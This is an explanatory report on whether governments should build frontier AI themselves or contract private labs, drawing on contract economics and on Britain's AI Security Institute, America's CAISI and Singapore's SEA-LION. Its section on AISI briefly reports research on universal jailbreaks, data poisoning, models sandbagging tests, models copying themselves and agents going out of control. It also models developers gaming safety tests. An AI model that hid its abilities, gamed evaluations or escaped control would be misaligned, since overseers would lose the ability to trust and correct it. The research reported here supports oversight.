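# Should governments build frontier AI themselves or contract private labs?

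## What exactly is a government choosing between?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, make almost all of them. Governments want to use these models for work ranging from answering citizens' questions to defence. They also want to know what harm the models could do.

A government can do such work in-house or contract it out. In the first case, a public body employs the staff and controls the results and the compute (computing power, or the chips that supply it). In the second, the government pays a private developer for research, adapted models or access to models. Many arrangements fall between the two. The choice also depends on the job, because some jobs can need at least a thousand times as much compute as others.

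### How developers make a frontier model

A model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model. Developers produce the weights by training the model. They feed it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, divides development into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a usable product, releasing it, and monitoring and updating it.

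Pre-training uses the most computing power, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips processing billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound for weeks or months. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, using worked examples and rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, as in mathematics. This stage takes less compute but much more labour. Between rounds of post-training, developers run evaluations to test what the model can do and whether it meets their specifications. According to the same review, recent gains in capability have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A government that budgeted for little beyond one enormous pre-training run would be planning around how frontier models were built a few years ago.

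Few organisations build frontier AI, in large part because it takes so many chips and so much money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier, and that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, was using about 600,000. Switzerland's public supercomputer, Alps, has 11,000 chips of a broadly similar class. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that total presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

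A government doesn't need its own data centres to build frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Running one lab also takes far less electricity than matching the whole American industry. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts is about 90% of Britain's generating capacity and half of France's, which rules out an industry the size of America's. But OpenAI's entire fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. By the same arithmetic, that is about 6% of British capacity, which would be difficult but possible to supply.

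Published prices for "training a model" are misleading because they usually cover only the final run, which produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6%. The rest went on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. OpenAI's share implies total spending of about 10 times the amount spent on final runs, whereas an earlier Epoch AI estimate puts the total compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times the final run. The difference is probably because the earlier estimate covers the development of one model and the later one covers a company's whole research programme.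 A government that wanted a single model would therefore face something like the lower multiple, but should expect the higher one if it meant to stay at the frontier year after year.

Latecomers may spend less because they can copy what the leaders learned through expensive trial and error. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

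Building a model also takes know-how, which a government cannot simply buy. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on state-backed models in Singapore and Switzerland, wrote *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments on acquiring large language models (the text-producing kind behind ChatGPT). They say teams underestimate the cost of training software. Free versions lag well behind the leading companies' own at the largest scale, and good software can double the efficiency of training. Hardware failures are also frequent. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Few people have experience of such runs, and Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can set a frontier project back by months or even years. Data is another obstacle, perhaps a worse one for a state than for a company. The Singaporean team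 gave up full pre-training partly because a government project could use only data it had a clear legal right to.

### Four jobs

"Building AI" covers at least four jobs.

The first is testing models, which means finding out what a model can do (help a novice break into a computer network, for example) and whether its safeguards survive deliberate attacks, known in the industry as red-teaming. A testing body needs people who can devise hard tests and enough compute to run a model many times, but it doesn't need to train one. It must also have access to the model, preferably before release, and the developer controls that access unless the law provides otherwise. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but the framework is voluntary and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had not published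 it by September. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both test models.

Safety research looks for ways to make models behave as their makers intend and to detect when they don't. Some of it requires only asking a model questions and reading the answers, but studying what happens inside a model, or how retraining changes it, requires the weights. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, but these models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities, though the gap in other fields may differ. Some safety questions also concern the leading companies' own methods, about which outsiders know little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds this especially true of systems that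 companies run only internally. A public laboratory can't study those systems without an agreement with the developer, however good its staff.

Adapting a model for public use means training an existing one further on a country's languages, laws or administrative records, or connecting it to government files that it can consult. This is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. Lu and colleagues give figures for two models with 70 billion weights each. Swiss public researchers trained theirs, Apertus, from scratch, which took about 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 chips. Singapore's SEA-LION programme adapted Meta's open-weight Llama to South-East Asian languages in about 76,000 chip-hours. The Swiss machines could have done the Singaporean job in less than a day, although this comparison is rough because the chips were not identical. Singapore needed so few chip-hours because Meta had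 already spent between 6 and 7 million training each of its own models of that size. Adaptation also requires good local data and tests in the local language. The Singaporean team found no good tests for Lao and Khmer and had to create them.

Training a frontier model requires everything described so far, at once and repeatedly. The step up from a national model is large. OpenAI's entire fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied all the chip-hours used for Apertus, a national model, in about three and a half hours.

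In practice, a government can do some of these jobs without doing the others. It can test models it could never build, and it can adapt a model with a team far too small for pre-training. Lu and colleagues' guide covers evaluation and red-teaming only as steps in building a model, so it has little to offer a government that only wants to test models.

### From paid access to a civil-service unit

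The table orders the main arrangements by state control, with the least at the top.

| Arrangement | Whose staff do the work | Who holds the weights | What limits the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access over the internet | The developer's | The developer | The developer can change, reprice or withdraw the model |
| Private copy on government servers | The developer's build it; the government's may run it | The developer, with a copy inside the government's perimeter | The licence |
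| Adapted licensed or open-weight model | The government's or a contractor's, on top of the developer's earlier work | The government holds the adapted version | The original training stays largely opaque |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | The contractor's | The state, if the contract provides for it | The state directs the staff only through the contract |
| Public research institute | The institute's | The institute | The institute's scientific autonomy |
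| Civil-service unit | Civil servants | The state, for anything the unit trains | Public-sector budgets and hiring rules |

Paid access is the quickest option to set up. The government connects to the developer's machines, pays by the amount of text processed, and sends its data outside its own network. A private copy keeps the data on the government's network and prevents the model from changing without notice. Whether it costs less depends on how heavily officials use it. Adapting a model gives the government some ownership, though if the model is licensed, the licence limits the government's rights.

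In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns the lab, including its site and equipment, and a company or university runs it under contract and employs the staff. The two options below it in the table have no contractor. A public research institute has its own management and usually its own scientific agenda, while a civil-service unit answers to a minister.

The rows are only roughly ordered, because the top three describe how a government gets hold of a model and the bottom three describe who does the work. A government can therefore pick one from each half. In Singapore, for example, a state-backed programme adapted an American company's open-weight model. A government can also pay a great deal for control over the people without getting control over the model, or the reverse. A civil-service unit that tests models through paid access has complete control over its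 staff but almost none over the models.

Lu and colleagues instead sort the options into buy, hybrid and build. Buying covers the first two rows of the table. Their hybrid class includes further training of a licensed model, a purchased model that draws on private government files, and joint ventures in which a foreign company supplies the model while the hardware and data stay in the country. Building covers training from scratch. It also covers adapting open-weight models, because the government keeps full control of the adapted version.

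Their "build" is also broader than in-house building. They define it by strategic control over the model's development, whatever the builder's legal form, so it includes ministries, universities, state-owned companies and even private firms over which the government has effective influence. That definition makes sense for a government that mainly fears dependence on foreign suppliers. It doesn't suit a comparison of public employment with private contracts, because a private company working under close state direction would count as a case of building, and its successes would be credited to the public sector. "Effective influence" is also hard to check from outside, and even the government may believe it has such influence until the first serious disagreement.

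*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) surveys nine governments and distinguishes outsourced provision, where the state contracts with private firms; networked collaboration, where it funds universities and non-profit institutes; state-corporate fusion, where it acts through investment funds and companies it owns or influences, as in China; and public options, which the government creates and runs itself alongside private ones. Sitaraman and Parek grant that outsourcing is fast, but they worry that a government that outsources understands the technology less well over time and then writes worse contracts. If they are right, the routes are not independent of each other, because a government needs some in-house skill to contract well.

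Ownership can change without any of these arrangements changing. A government might nationalise a developer outright or buy shares in one. In June 2026, President Trump was exploring the idea of buying shares (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

### Five criteria

Lu and colleagues compare buying with building along seven dimensions, including national sovereignty, fit with local culture and regional economic standing. These mostly concern whether a country should have its own model. Five narrower criteria are more useful for deciding who should build it, provided that each comes with evidence a sceptic could look up.

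- Cost is all the public money that a stated job consumes over a stated period. It includes salaries, compute, failed experiments and the expense of moving to another supplier or model at the end. Budgets, contracts and audit reports should show it. The price of a final training run is only a part.
- Talent is the ability of the organisation doing the work to hire people who have done such work before, and to keep them. The evidence is in vacancy rates, refused offers and length of service.
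- Speed needs two measurements: the months between the decision to fund a job and the first result that anyone can use, and how far that result lags behind the frontier on the day it arrives. A model that a team adapts in three months may still be two years out of date.
- Accountability is the power of people outside the project, such as legislators, auditors, judges and journalists, to see what it is doing, to question someone responsible and to stop it. For each route one can list the legal powers and then look for occasions when somebody used them.
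- Safety priorities are the risks an organisation has undertaken to work on and the limits it has set on its own conduct. The danger is displacement, in which the wishes of a government customer or master replace those priorities. To check for it, compare the organisation's stated commitments, its spending on them and what it publishes before and after it takes a government contract or gets a new minister. New evidence about a risk can also change priorities, quite properly, and telling that apart from displacement will sometimes come down to judgement.

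## What does economic theory say about making or buying?

Economists have studied the choice between public employment and private contracts for decades, mostly for prisons, schools and refuse collection. They argue that the choice matters mainly because contracts leave out some of what a government wants. If a government could write down everything it wanted, it could put the same demands and rewards into a civil servant's job description or a company's contract, and get the same work either way.

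Economists call a contract incomplete when it cannot specify in advance everything the buyer cares about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which applies this branch of economics to how developers set an AI system's goals, lists several causes. Nobody can foresee every situation, describing them all would be too expensive, and some terms cost too much to enforce. The two sides may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. A party that notices a gap may also keep quiet to avoid revealing what it knows.

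All of these apply when a government buys AI. A ministry that signs a three-year contract can't describe the models that will exist by the end of it, and the developer knows far more than the ministry about how its models fail. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a study of American military purchasing, starts from the plausible assumption that neither of the two legal frameworks it compares is ideal for AI without changes.

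### Who decides what the contract leaves open?

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents the best-known model of this choice. A government wants a service that depends on a facility (a prison, in the paper's main example), and one manager runs it, either as a public employee or as a private contractor who owns it. The contract sets a price for a basic service. Whoever owns the facility has the residual control rights, the right to decide anything the contract doesn't cover. In a prison, that includes hiring cheaper guards. In an AI contract, it might include how many days to spend attacking a model's safeguards before declaring them sound.

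In this model, whether a facility counts as public or private depends on who holds the control rights, not who has legal title to the building. Hart and colleagues point out that a government can own a prison and sell a company the right to run it for some years, which gives the company the control rights for that period. By the same reasoning, a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory counts as private to the extent that the contractor makes the decisions.

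The manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Compared with the basic service, society gains:

−b(e) + c(e) + β(i) − e − i

Here c(e) is the money saved, b(e) is the resulting loss of quality, and β(i) is the value of the improvements net of their cost. The efforts e and i are also costs, so they are subtracted.

A contractor can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps all the savings while the government bears the harm. Improvements work differently. The government owes nothing extra for them, so the contractor has to negotiate a higher price, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises:

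c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i

The harm, b(e), has disappeared from the calculation. A public employee, by contrast, needs the government's approval for any change. The two sides then bargain over the whole net gain, harm included. But the employee bargains from a weak position, because the government can take a good idea and have somebody else carry it out. Only a fraction of the gain, λ (lambda), depends on this particular employee, who gets half of that fraction. The employee maximises:

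(λ/2)[−b(e) + c(e) + β(i)] − e − i

λ is 1 for someone irreplaceable and falls towards 0 as replacement gets easier. The contractor cuts costs too much and improves quality somewhat too little. The employee takes proper account of the harm from cutting costs, but does too little to cut costs or improve quality.

### A worked example

Suppose that λ = 0.5, and that c = 4√e and β = 4√i, so that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before.

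The contractor keeps cutting costs until one more unit of effort saves only one unit of money. The extra saving is 2/√e, which equals 1 when e = 4. The contractor gets half of the extra gain from improvements, or 1/√i, which equals 1 when i = 1. The employee gets only a quarter of any net gain (half of λ), which gives i = 0.25 and a very small e that depends on the harm. The table shows the results for two levels of harm.

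| Harm from cost-cutting | Who does the work | e | i | Money saved | Harm | Improvement | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2√e | Contractor | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| b = 2√e | Employee | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.19 |
| b = 3.6√e | Contractor | 4 | 1 | 8 | 7.2 | 4 | −0.2 |
| b = 3.6√e | Employee | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 2 | 1.77 |

(Hart and colleagues assume that each further cut does at least as much harm as the last. A square root breaks that assumption, but it keeps the arithmetic short and does no damage here, because the net gain from cutting still has diminishing returns.)

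The ranking flips because the contractor doesn't bear the harm and so makes the same cost cuts whether they are mildly or severely damaging. Society's gain from contracting therefore falls by 3.2 in the worse case. The employee, who was barely cutting costs, cuts even less, and society loses only 0.42. Nearly all the value of the in-house route comes from quality improvements, which the harm doesn't affect. The two routes break even when the harm is about 2.5√e. Both fall well short of the ideal, which is 5.0 in the milder case and about 4.0 in the worse one.

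The result also depends on λ. If the employee were irreplaceable (λ = 1), the in-house route would yield 3.75 in the milder case and beat the contractor. The break-even point is a λ of about 0.74. This should matter for AI, because few people have run large training jobs or devised hard tests, which suggests a high λ. But a high λ helps only if these people can use their scarcity to bargain for pay or something else they value. A civil service with fixed pay scales prevents much of that bargaining, so its specialists may have weak incentives however hard they are to replace.

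A bigger problem with applying the model to AI is that it compares the same manager, with the same abilities, under two different owners. That comparison doesn't apply to a government that can't hire anyone able to train a frontier AI system.

### Prisons, weapons and armies

The model predicts that contractors will always be cheaper and that their quality may be better or worse. The evidence on prisons that Hart and colleagues assembled fits this but is limited, as they admit. Private prisons in America cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. In Tennessee, a state evaluation counted 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over 15 months in one private prison, against 21 and 51 in two public ones, though the evaluators thought differences in reporting might explain some of the gap.

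A contract for a detention centre in New Jersey failed in a different way. A company called ESMOR won it with a low bid that assumed low wages, then hired guards whose previous job was guarding goods in warehouses. The contract allowed this, but ESMOR also skimped on training, which the contract did not allow, and the immigration service that had hired the company failed to do all it could to enforce the terms. In 1995 the detainees rioted and the guards ran away. So a government needs to be willing and able to enforce the terms it manages to write, which supports Sitaraman and Parek's worry about governments that outsource their expertise along with the work.

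The basic model also assumes that politicians want what is good for the public. When Hart and colleagues drop this assumption, they find that politicians may contract out too much or too little. A corrupt politician will contract out too much, because a company that expects to profit from a contract can pay a larger bribe for it than a would-be employee can pay for a job. A politician who wants to reward supporters with public jobs will contract out too little. Both temptations exist in AI, since developers have a great deal of money to lobby with and politicians could give supporters good jobs at a national AI laboratory.

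Two of their other examples are closer to AI than prisons are. They favour private companies for making weapons because the buyer can specify and test a weapon's performance and new designs are extremely valuable, even though cutting corners could do serious harm. They favour the state for running foreign policy and the armed forces because nobody can say in advance what either will have to do. If a private company ran foreign policy, the government would have to pay it to agree to every change in policy. If a private company owned the nuclear arsenal, it could demand a huge payment in an emergency. A public general could try the same thing, but the government could dismiss him at once on suspicion. With a company, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and by then it might be too late.

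Whether a frontier model is more like a weapon or an army depends on its use. A ministry that wants a model to translate court records can set an accuracy target and check the output, so the reasoning about weapons applies, as does the case for contracting. A government that relies on a model for whatever comes up, including emergencies, is closer to the army case. It should then care a great deal about who can switch the model off, which depends more on the form of access than on who employs the staff.

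### Loyalty and lock-in

Governments everywhere use public bureaucracies, although most people think they are inefficient. In *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1999) argues that they suit some transactions and not others. He concentrates on transactions that only a sovereign state undertakes, with foreign affairs as the leading example. These require what he calls probity, meaning loyalty and rectitude in carrying them out. A government needs its diplomats to report honestly and follow instructions faithfully, even where no court could establish that they hadn't.

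For work like that, some features of bureaucracy that people usually complain about are advantages. Officials whose pay doesn't depend on results have less to gain from slanting a report. Job security lets them deliver bad news with less fear of dismissal, and a long career gives them time to absorb the service's standards.

Of the four jobs, testing models probably needs probity the most. A tester learns how to get dangerous help from a model, may handle secret information about weapons, and may have to tell a minister that a popular product is unsafe. A private testing company that earns most of its income from developers has a reason to soften that message. But Dagdeviren and Robertson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, argue that Williamson's framework is underdeveloped outside sovereign work and could be made to support almost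 any arrangement. They have a point, because anyone who already wants a job done in-house can say that it needs probity. The case for probity should therefore rest on something that can be checked separately, such as whether the supplier has other customers who would gain from a dishonest answer.

Williamson also explained lock-in, which he called the fundamental transformation. Before a government signs a contract, several companies may be competing for it. Afterwards, the government connects its records to the winner's system, trains its officials to use it and gives the winner's staff security clearance. It would have to repeat these investments to switch to a rival. The government is now negotiating with a single supplier, which can charge more for changes or refuse to make them.

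In his Nobel lecture, Williamson distinguishes his approach from that of Hart and colleagues. Theirs belongs to a group of theories that focus on setting the right incentives before the contract begins, while his focuses on how the parties govern their relationship once it is under way. An AI buyer following his approach would focus on the clauses about price changes, notice periods and what the supplier must hand over when the contract ends.

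Lock-in is much worse in some AI contracts than in others. An office that uses a chatbot through paid access can switch suppliers fairly easily if it hasn't built much around that model. An agency that has paid a company to retrain a closed model on the agency's records may have to pay for the retraining again if it switches. Building in-house doesn't remove lock-in if the team starts from a licensed model.

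Hart and colleagues assume that the government has no other facility to turn to and that the contractor has no other customer. The second assumption is false for the leading AI developers, which sell to companies and individuals worldwide. They can walk away from a government contract more easily than a prison operator could. They can also earn money elsewhere from an improvement that the government wouldn't pay for, which should make their incentive to improve quality stronger than the model suggests. The same holds for safety only if other customers notice it and will pay for it.

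### What if the contractor wants more safety than the buyer?

In the model, the contractor lowers quality that the government tries to protect. But an AI developer may want stricter limits on the use of its models than the government does, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses.

In the severe-harm case of the worked example, contracting yielded −0.2 and in-house work 1.77. If the contractor instead minds the harm as much as society does, it cuts costs far less (e falls from 4 to 0.04), and society's gain from contracting rises to 3.04. Contracting beats in-house work once the contractor gives the harm a little over a third of its true weight. Any claim that private developers will skimp on safety therefore depends on an estimate of how much they care about safety, and how much they will still care when a competitor is about to overtake them.

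Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, argue that whoever values a project most should own it, even if someone else invests in it. In their school example, a government can make an improvement at a cost of 2, which is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares about the children. If the government owns the school, the charity has no reason to contribute, because it knows the government will keep any improvement going. The government would spend 2 to gain only 1, so it doesn't make the improvement. If the charity owns the school, it needs the government to complete the improvement and has to offer it a share of the benefit. They split the total of 6 equally, so the government spends 2 to gain 3 and makes the improvement.

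Applied to AI, this suggests that a state with plenty of compute but only a mild interest in safety should leave control with a developer that cares more about safety. That conclusion warrants caution for several reasons.

- The equal split matters. Schmitz, in *Incomplete Contracts and Optimal Ownership of Public Goods*, shows that, however much each side values the project, some division of bargaining power makes government ownership best and another makes private ownership best. A state that can pass laws and a developer with customers worldwide have no particular reason to split things equally.
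- Bargaining also has to go smoothly. A later discussion paper with the same title as Besley and Ghatak's, *Government versus private ownership of public goods*, finds that once negotiations involve friction, the best owner depends on the technology as well as on who cares most.
- Ownership has to stay where the parties put it. If the charity could hand over the school at no cost once the government had invested, it would do so, and the government, expecting this, wouldn't invest. Besley and Ghatak think that transferring a real project is difficult enough to prevent this. Model weights are files, and copying them is easy.
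- The two sides have to want roughly the same thing. Besley and Ghatak consider a charity and a government that both want a good school but disagree about religious teaching, and find that if the disagreement is large enough, ownership by the keener party may no longer be best. A developer that wants its model never to help with a certain kind of weapon and a defence ministry that wants exactly that help don't disagree about how much quality to buy. They disagree about what quality is.

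Besley and Ghatak also consider a company that gets only money from the project. It should be the owner only if its own investment, which in practice means its expertise, matters enough. This argument for private AI developers is much more modest and better supported, because it relies on their skill rather than their motives.

There is also a political objection. If an elected government wants less safety than a developer does, it isn't obvious that the developer should prevail. Besley and Ghatak note that private bodies can be overzealous, providing more of something than the public wants. In their model, the best arrangement is the one that is best for the two parties negotiating, and the public may not agree with either.

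### What if nobody can measure safety?

Everything so far depends on Hart and colleagues' assumption that the government and the contractor can both see how good the service is but can't prove it to a court. That is reasonable for a prison, since an experienced inspector can tell a bad one from a good one. With AI, the developer itself may not know whether a model is safe. Both sides may have only test results to go on, and a model can pass a test for the wrong reasons.

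*Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments* (Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian, 2004) studies this situation using teachers. A teacher can educate the children or drill them for the exam. Parents can't see which the teacher is doing, so they judge the teacher by exam results, which reflect both. Rewarding results more generously leads teachers to do more of both, and no reward based on results can encourage education without also encouraging drilling.

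Like the teacher, a developer paid for its safety scores can raise them without improving safety. Suppose that effort g on real safety is worth 2√g, while effort t on the test alone adds 2√t to the score and nothing to safety. If the government pays r for each point, the developer chooses g = t = r², and society gains 2r − 2r² after subtracting both kinds of effort. Full-strength incentives (r = 1) would be best if gaming were impossible, yielding 1, but here they yield 0 because the effort spent on the test cancels the net gain from real safety work. The best choice is half-strength incentives (r = 0.5), which yield 0.5.

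Weak incentives may therefore be the right ones, but Acemoglu and colleagues argue that private organisations have trouble sticking to them because competition pushes firms to reward whoever looks most successful. A government may find it easier to commit to flat pay, partly because it can limit comparisons between rival providers and partly because politicians who may lose the next election have less to gain from pursuing results. Acemoglu and colleagues see this as one reason states run so many schools and pension schemes.

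This is the strongest theoretical argument for keeping some AI safety work within government, and it holds even if developers are well-meaning. But flat pay reduces real effort as well as gaming, and in the example the best possible result is half of what accurate measurement would allow. The argument also weakens if a state lab becomes a matter of national prestige, because ministers will then want impressive scores as much as any company does.

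Better measurement is therefore valuable to a government whether it builds or contracts, because a reliable test lets it put in a contract what it could otherwise only hope for. But the quality of testing is itself hard to measure. When a tester reports finding nothing dangerous, the government can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the tester didn't look hard enough, and a tester paid for each flaw has a reason to report many trivial ones.

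## What have governments built themselves, and how close to the frontier is it?

Public bodies do three of the four jobs. They test the newest models, do some safety research, and adapt models that companies have released. A few have also trained models from scratch, but none of those is a frontier model today.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The government made it a permanent body that November. Hogarth still chairs it, and it is a civil-service unit within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

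The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, not counting policy and operations staff. In its annual report and accounts for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) gives the same figure for technical staff and allocates the institute £240 million over the four years to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year, which is slightly less than it has now. Both annual sums are under $100 million, and Anthropic spent more than that on compute and infrastructure on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Testing is cheap by comparison because the developer has already paid to train the model.

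AISI has priority use of public supercomputers and has tested more than 30 advanced models, some before release, under access agreements with the main developers. These agreements are voluntary, so AISI's ability to do its job depends on staying on good terms with the companies it examines. The number of models tested is a weak measure of its work, because a quick check counts the same as a month of attacks.

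The AI Security Institute's individual results are better evidence. In one evaluation, it compared the cyber skills of leading open-weight and closed models. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This is useful to a government because the gap is roughly how long it has to prepare. A company can restrict access to a closed model with dangerous skills, but nobody can restrict an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The result also fits Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months.

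A larger study, with more than 76,000 participants, tested how well AI models persuade people. It was published in *Science*, and *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), lists it among the year's main achievements. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Post-training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Model size and tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. AISI worked with university researchers on the study, and some of the 19 were open-weight models that the team had retrained itself.

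AISI also tests safeguards by trying to break them. According to Beaumont, AISI's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks (methods that defeat a model's safeguards on many requests). A developer can reproduce a working attack within minutes, so results like these make it easier to tell a careful tester from a lazy one, though they don't show how many attacks AISI missed.

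Much of the institute's safety research also relies on developers. It worked with Anthropic to study data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data, and found that even a tiny amount can affect the finished model. It has an agreement with Google DeepMind to share data and publish jointly on several subjects, including whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. On its own, it has developed ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, and a set of tests for early signs that a model can copy itself. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which companies and other governments use.

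Most of this evidence comes from AISI or its parent department, and both have reasons to describe AISI's work favourably. The parts outsiders can check, such as the peer-reviewed paper and other organisations' use of Inspect, suggest that the technical work is good. They don't show how often a developer has delayed or changed a model because of what AISI found.

### Its American counterpart

CAISI does a similar job with far less money, although it is in the same country as most of the leading developers. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The Biden administration created CAISI within the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards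 for Super Intelligence.

It has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites the news site The Information. With a budget of $10 million, the centre is unlikely to have many people who could replace them.

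CAISI used to publish evaluations, including one in September 2025 of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones. By August 2026 it had stopped publishing, and Congress was asking why. It still has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, so it may be doing good unpublished work on frontier models, but outsiders can't confirm that and other researchers can't build on the results.

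The two institutes began at about the same time, and both employ public servants to test models. They have turned out differently, so governments should not treat in-house work as a single option with one likely result. A government that builds its own testing body must also keep funding it and keep somebody in charge.

Both countries have considered enlarging theirs, and Britain has gone further. Before its October 2026 Budget, the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money covers the same four years as the £240 million, it raises the average from £60 million to £90 million a year. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents (models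 that take actions on computers by themselves) go out of control.

In the United States, a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress would still have to provide the money separately. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money. In November its allocation was still $10 million.

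### Tools built around other people's models

The easiest way for a public body to adapt a model is to write software around it without changing the model itself. DSIT has built several such tools for British officials. It reports that Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations, has matched human accuracy and saved £200,000 and 2,418 staff hours across three consultations. It also reports that Extract has cut the time needed to process a planning document from two hours to 40 seconds. The savings from Consult are small so far, but the tools work well enough for other public bodies to use them, and building them didn't require training a large model.

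Singapore's skills agency did something similar with a purchased model, which answers questions by retrieving records from the agency's private database. Lu and colleagues report that the agency analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way and processes the data 62.5 times faster than before, without giving citizens' information to the model's developer.

New York City spent more than $600,000 building a chatbot to help business owners understand the city's rules, but the bot gave unreliable legal advice and the city shut it down. Lu and colleagues call the bot "internally developed" and use it to illustrate the risks of governments building their own AI. That description is misleading, because the city ran the bot on Microsoft's Azure AI service. Like DSIT, New York bought the underlying AI and built an application on top of it.

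The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a government can train a model, but better evidence that a government that buys a capable model still has to test what it builds with it. Lu and colleagues suggest that a reliable commercial model that looks up official documents may be safer than building one. But New York's bot already had much of that design, since it drew on the city's own web pages for businesses. The city probably didn't have people who knew the law test the bot thoroughly before the public started relying on it. The $600,000 also can't be used as a price for in-house work, because Lu and colleagues don't separate what the city paid its own staff from what it paid suppliers.

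### Why Singapore stopped training from scratch

Singapore decided to build a language model in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. It mainly wanted to learn how to train such models, and was secondarily concerned about sending sensitive data to outside companies. The model, SEA-LION, has now gone through four versions. Lu and colleagues explain why each version was developed differently from the one before.

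For the first SEA-LION release, in late 2023, the team trained two small models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. They did this partly because they wanted businesses to be able to use SEA-LION, and the licence for Meta's first Llama model, a possible starting point, prohibited commercial use.

By the second version, companies had released more models under permissive licences. These models were already good at general tasks, but they had been trained on too little Khmer, Burmese and Lao to be of much use in those languages. Frontier developers were training ever larger models on ever more data, and the Singaporean team could not collect enough legally usable text to keep up. So it took an existing model and continued the pre-training with regional text. This works like ordinary pre-training, except that it starts from the weights of a finished model instead of random numbers.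 The model keeps most of its existing abilities while learning the new languages.

The team tried this on a model with 8 billion weights and then, for the third version, on a Llama model with 70 billion. It added about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta had trained the Llama 3 models, so Singapore's share of the pre-training was a little over 1%. The team then trained the model to follow instructions, using 12.3 million examples in English and 4.5 million in South-East Asian languages. It presumably used so much English to preserve the model's general abilities.

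The fourth version shrank to 27 billion weights because users in the region had told the team that large models cost too much to run. In a common format each weight takes up two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text. That requires at least two Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. A model with 27 billion weights needs 54 gigabytes and fits on one. Compressed formats reduce both figures, usually with some loss of quality. The team had also concluded that it didn't need to compete with the frontier, because companies kept releasing better open models that it could adapt.

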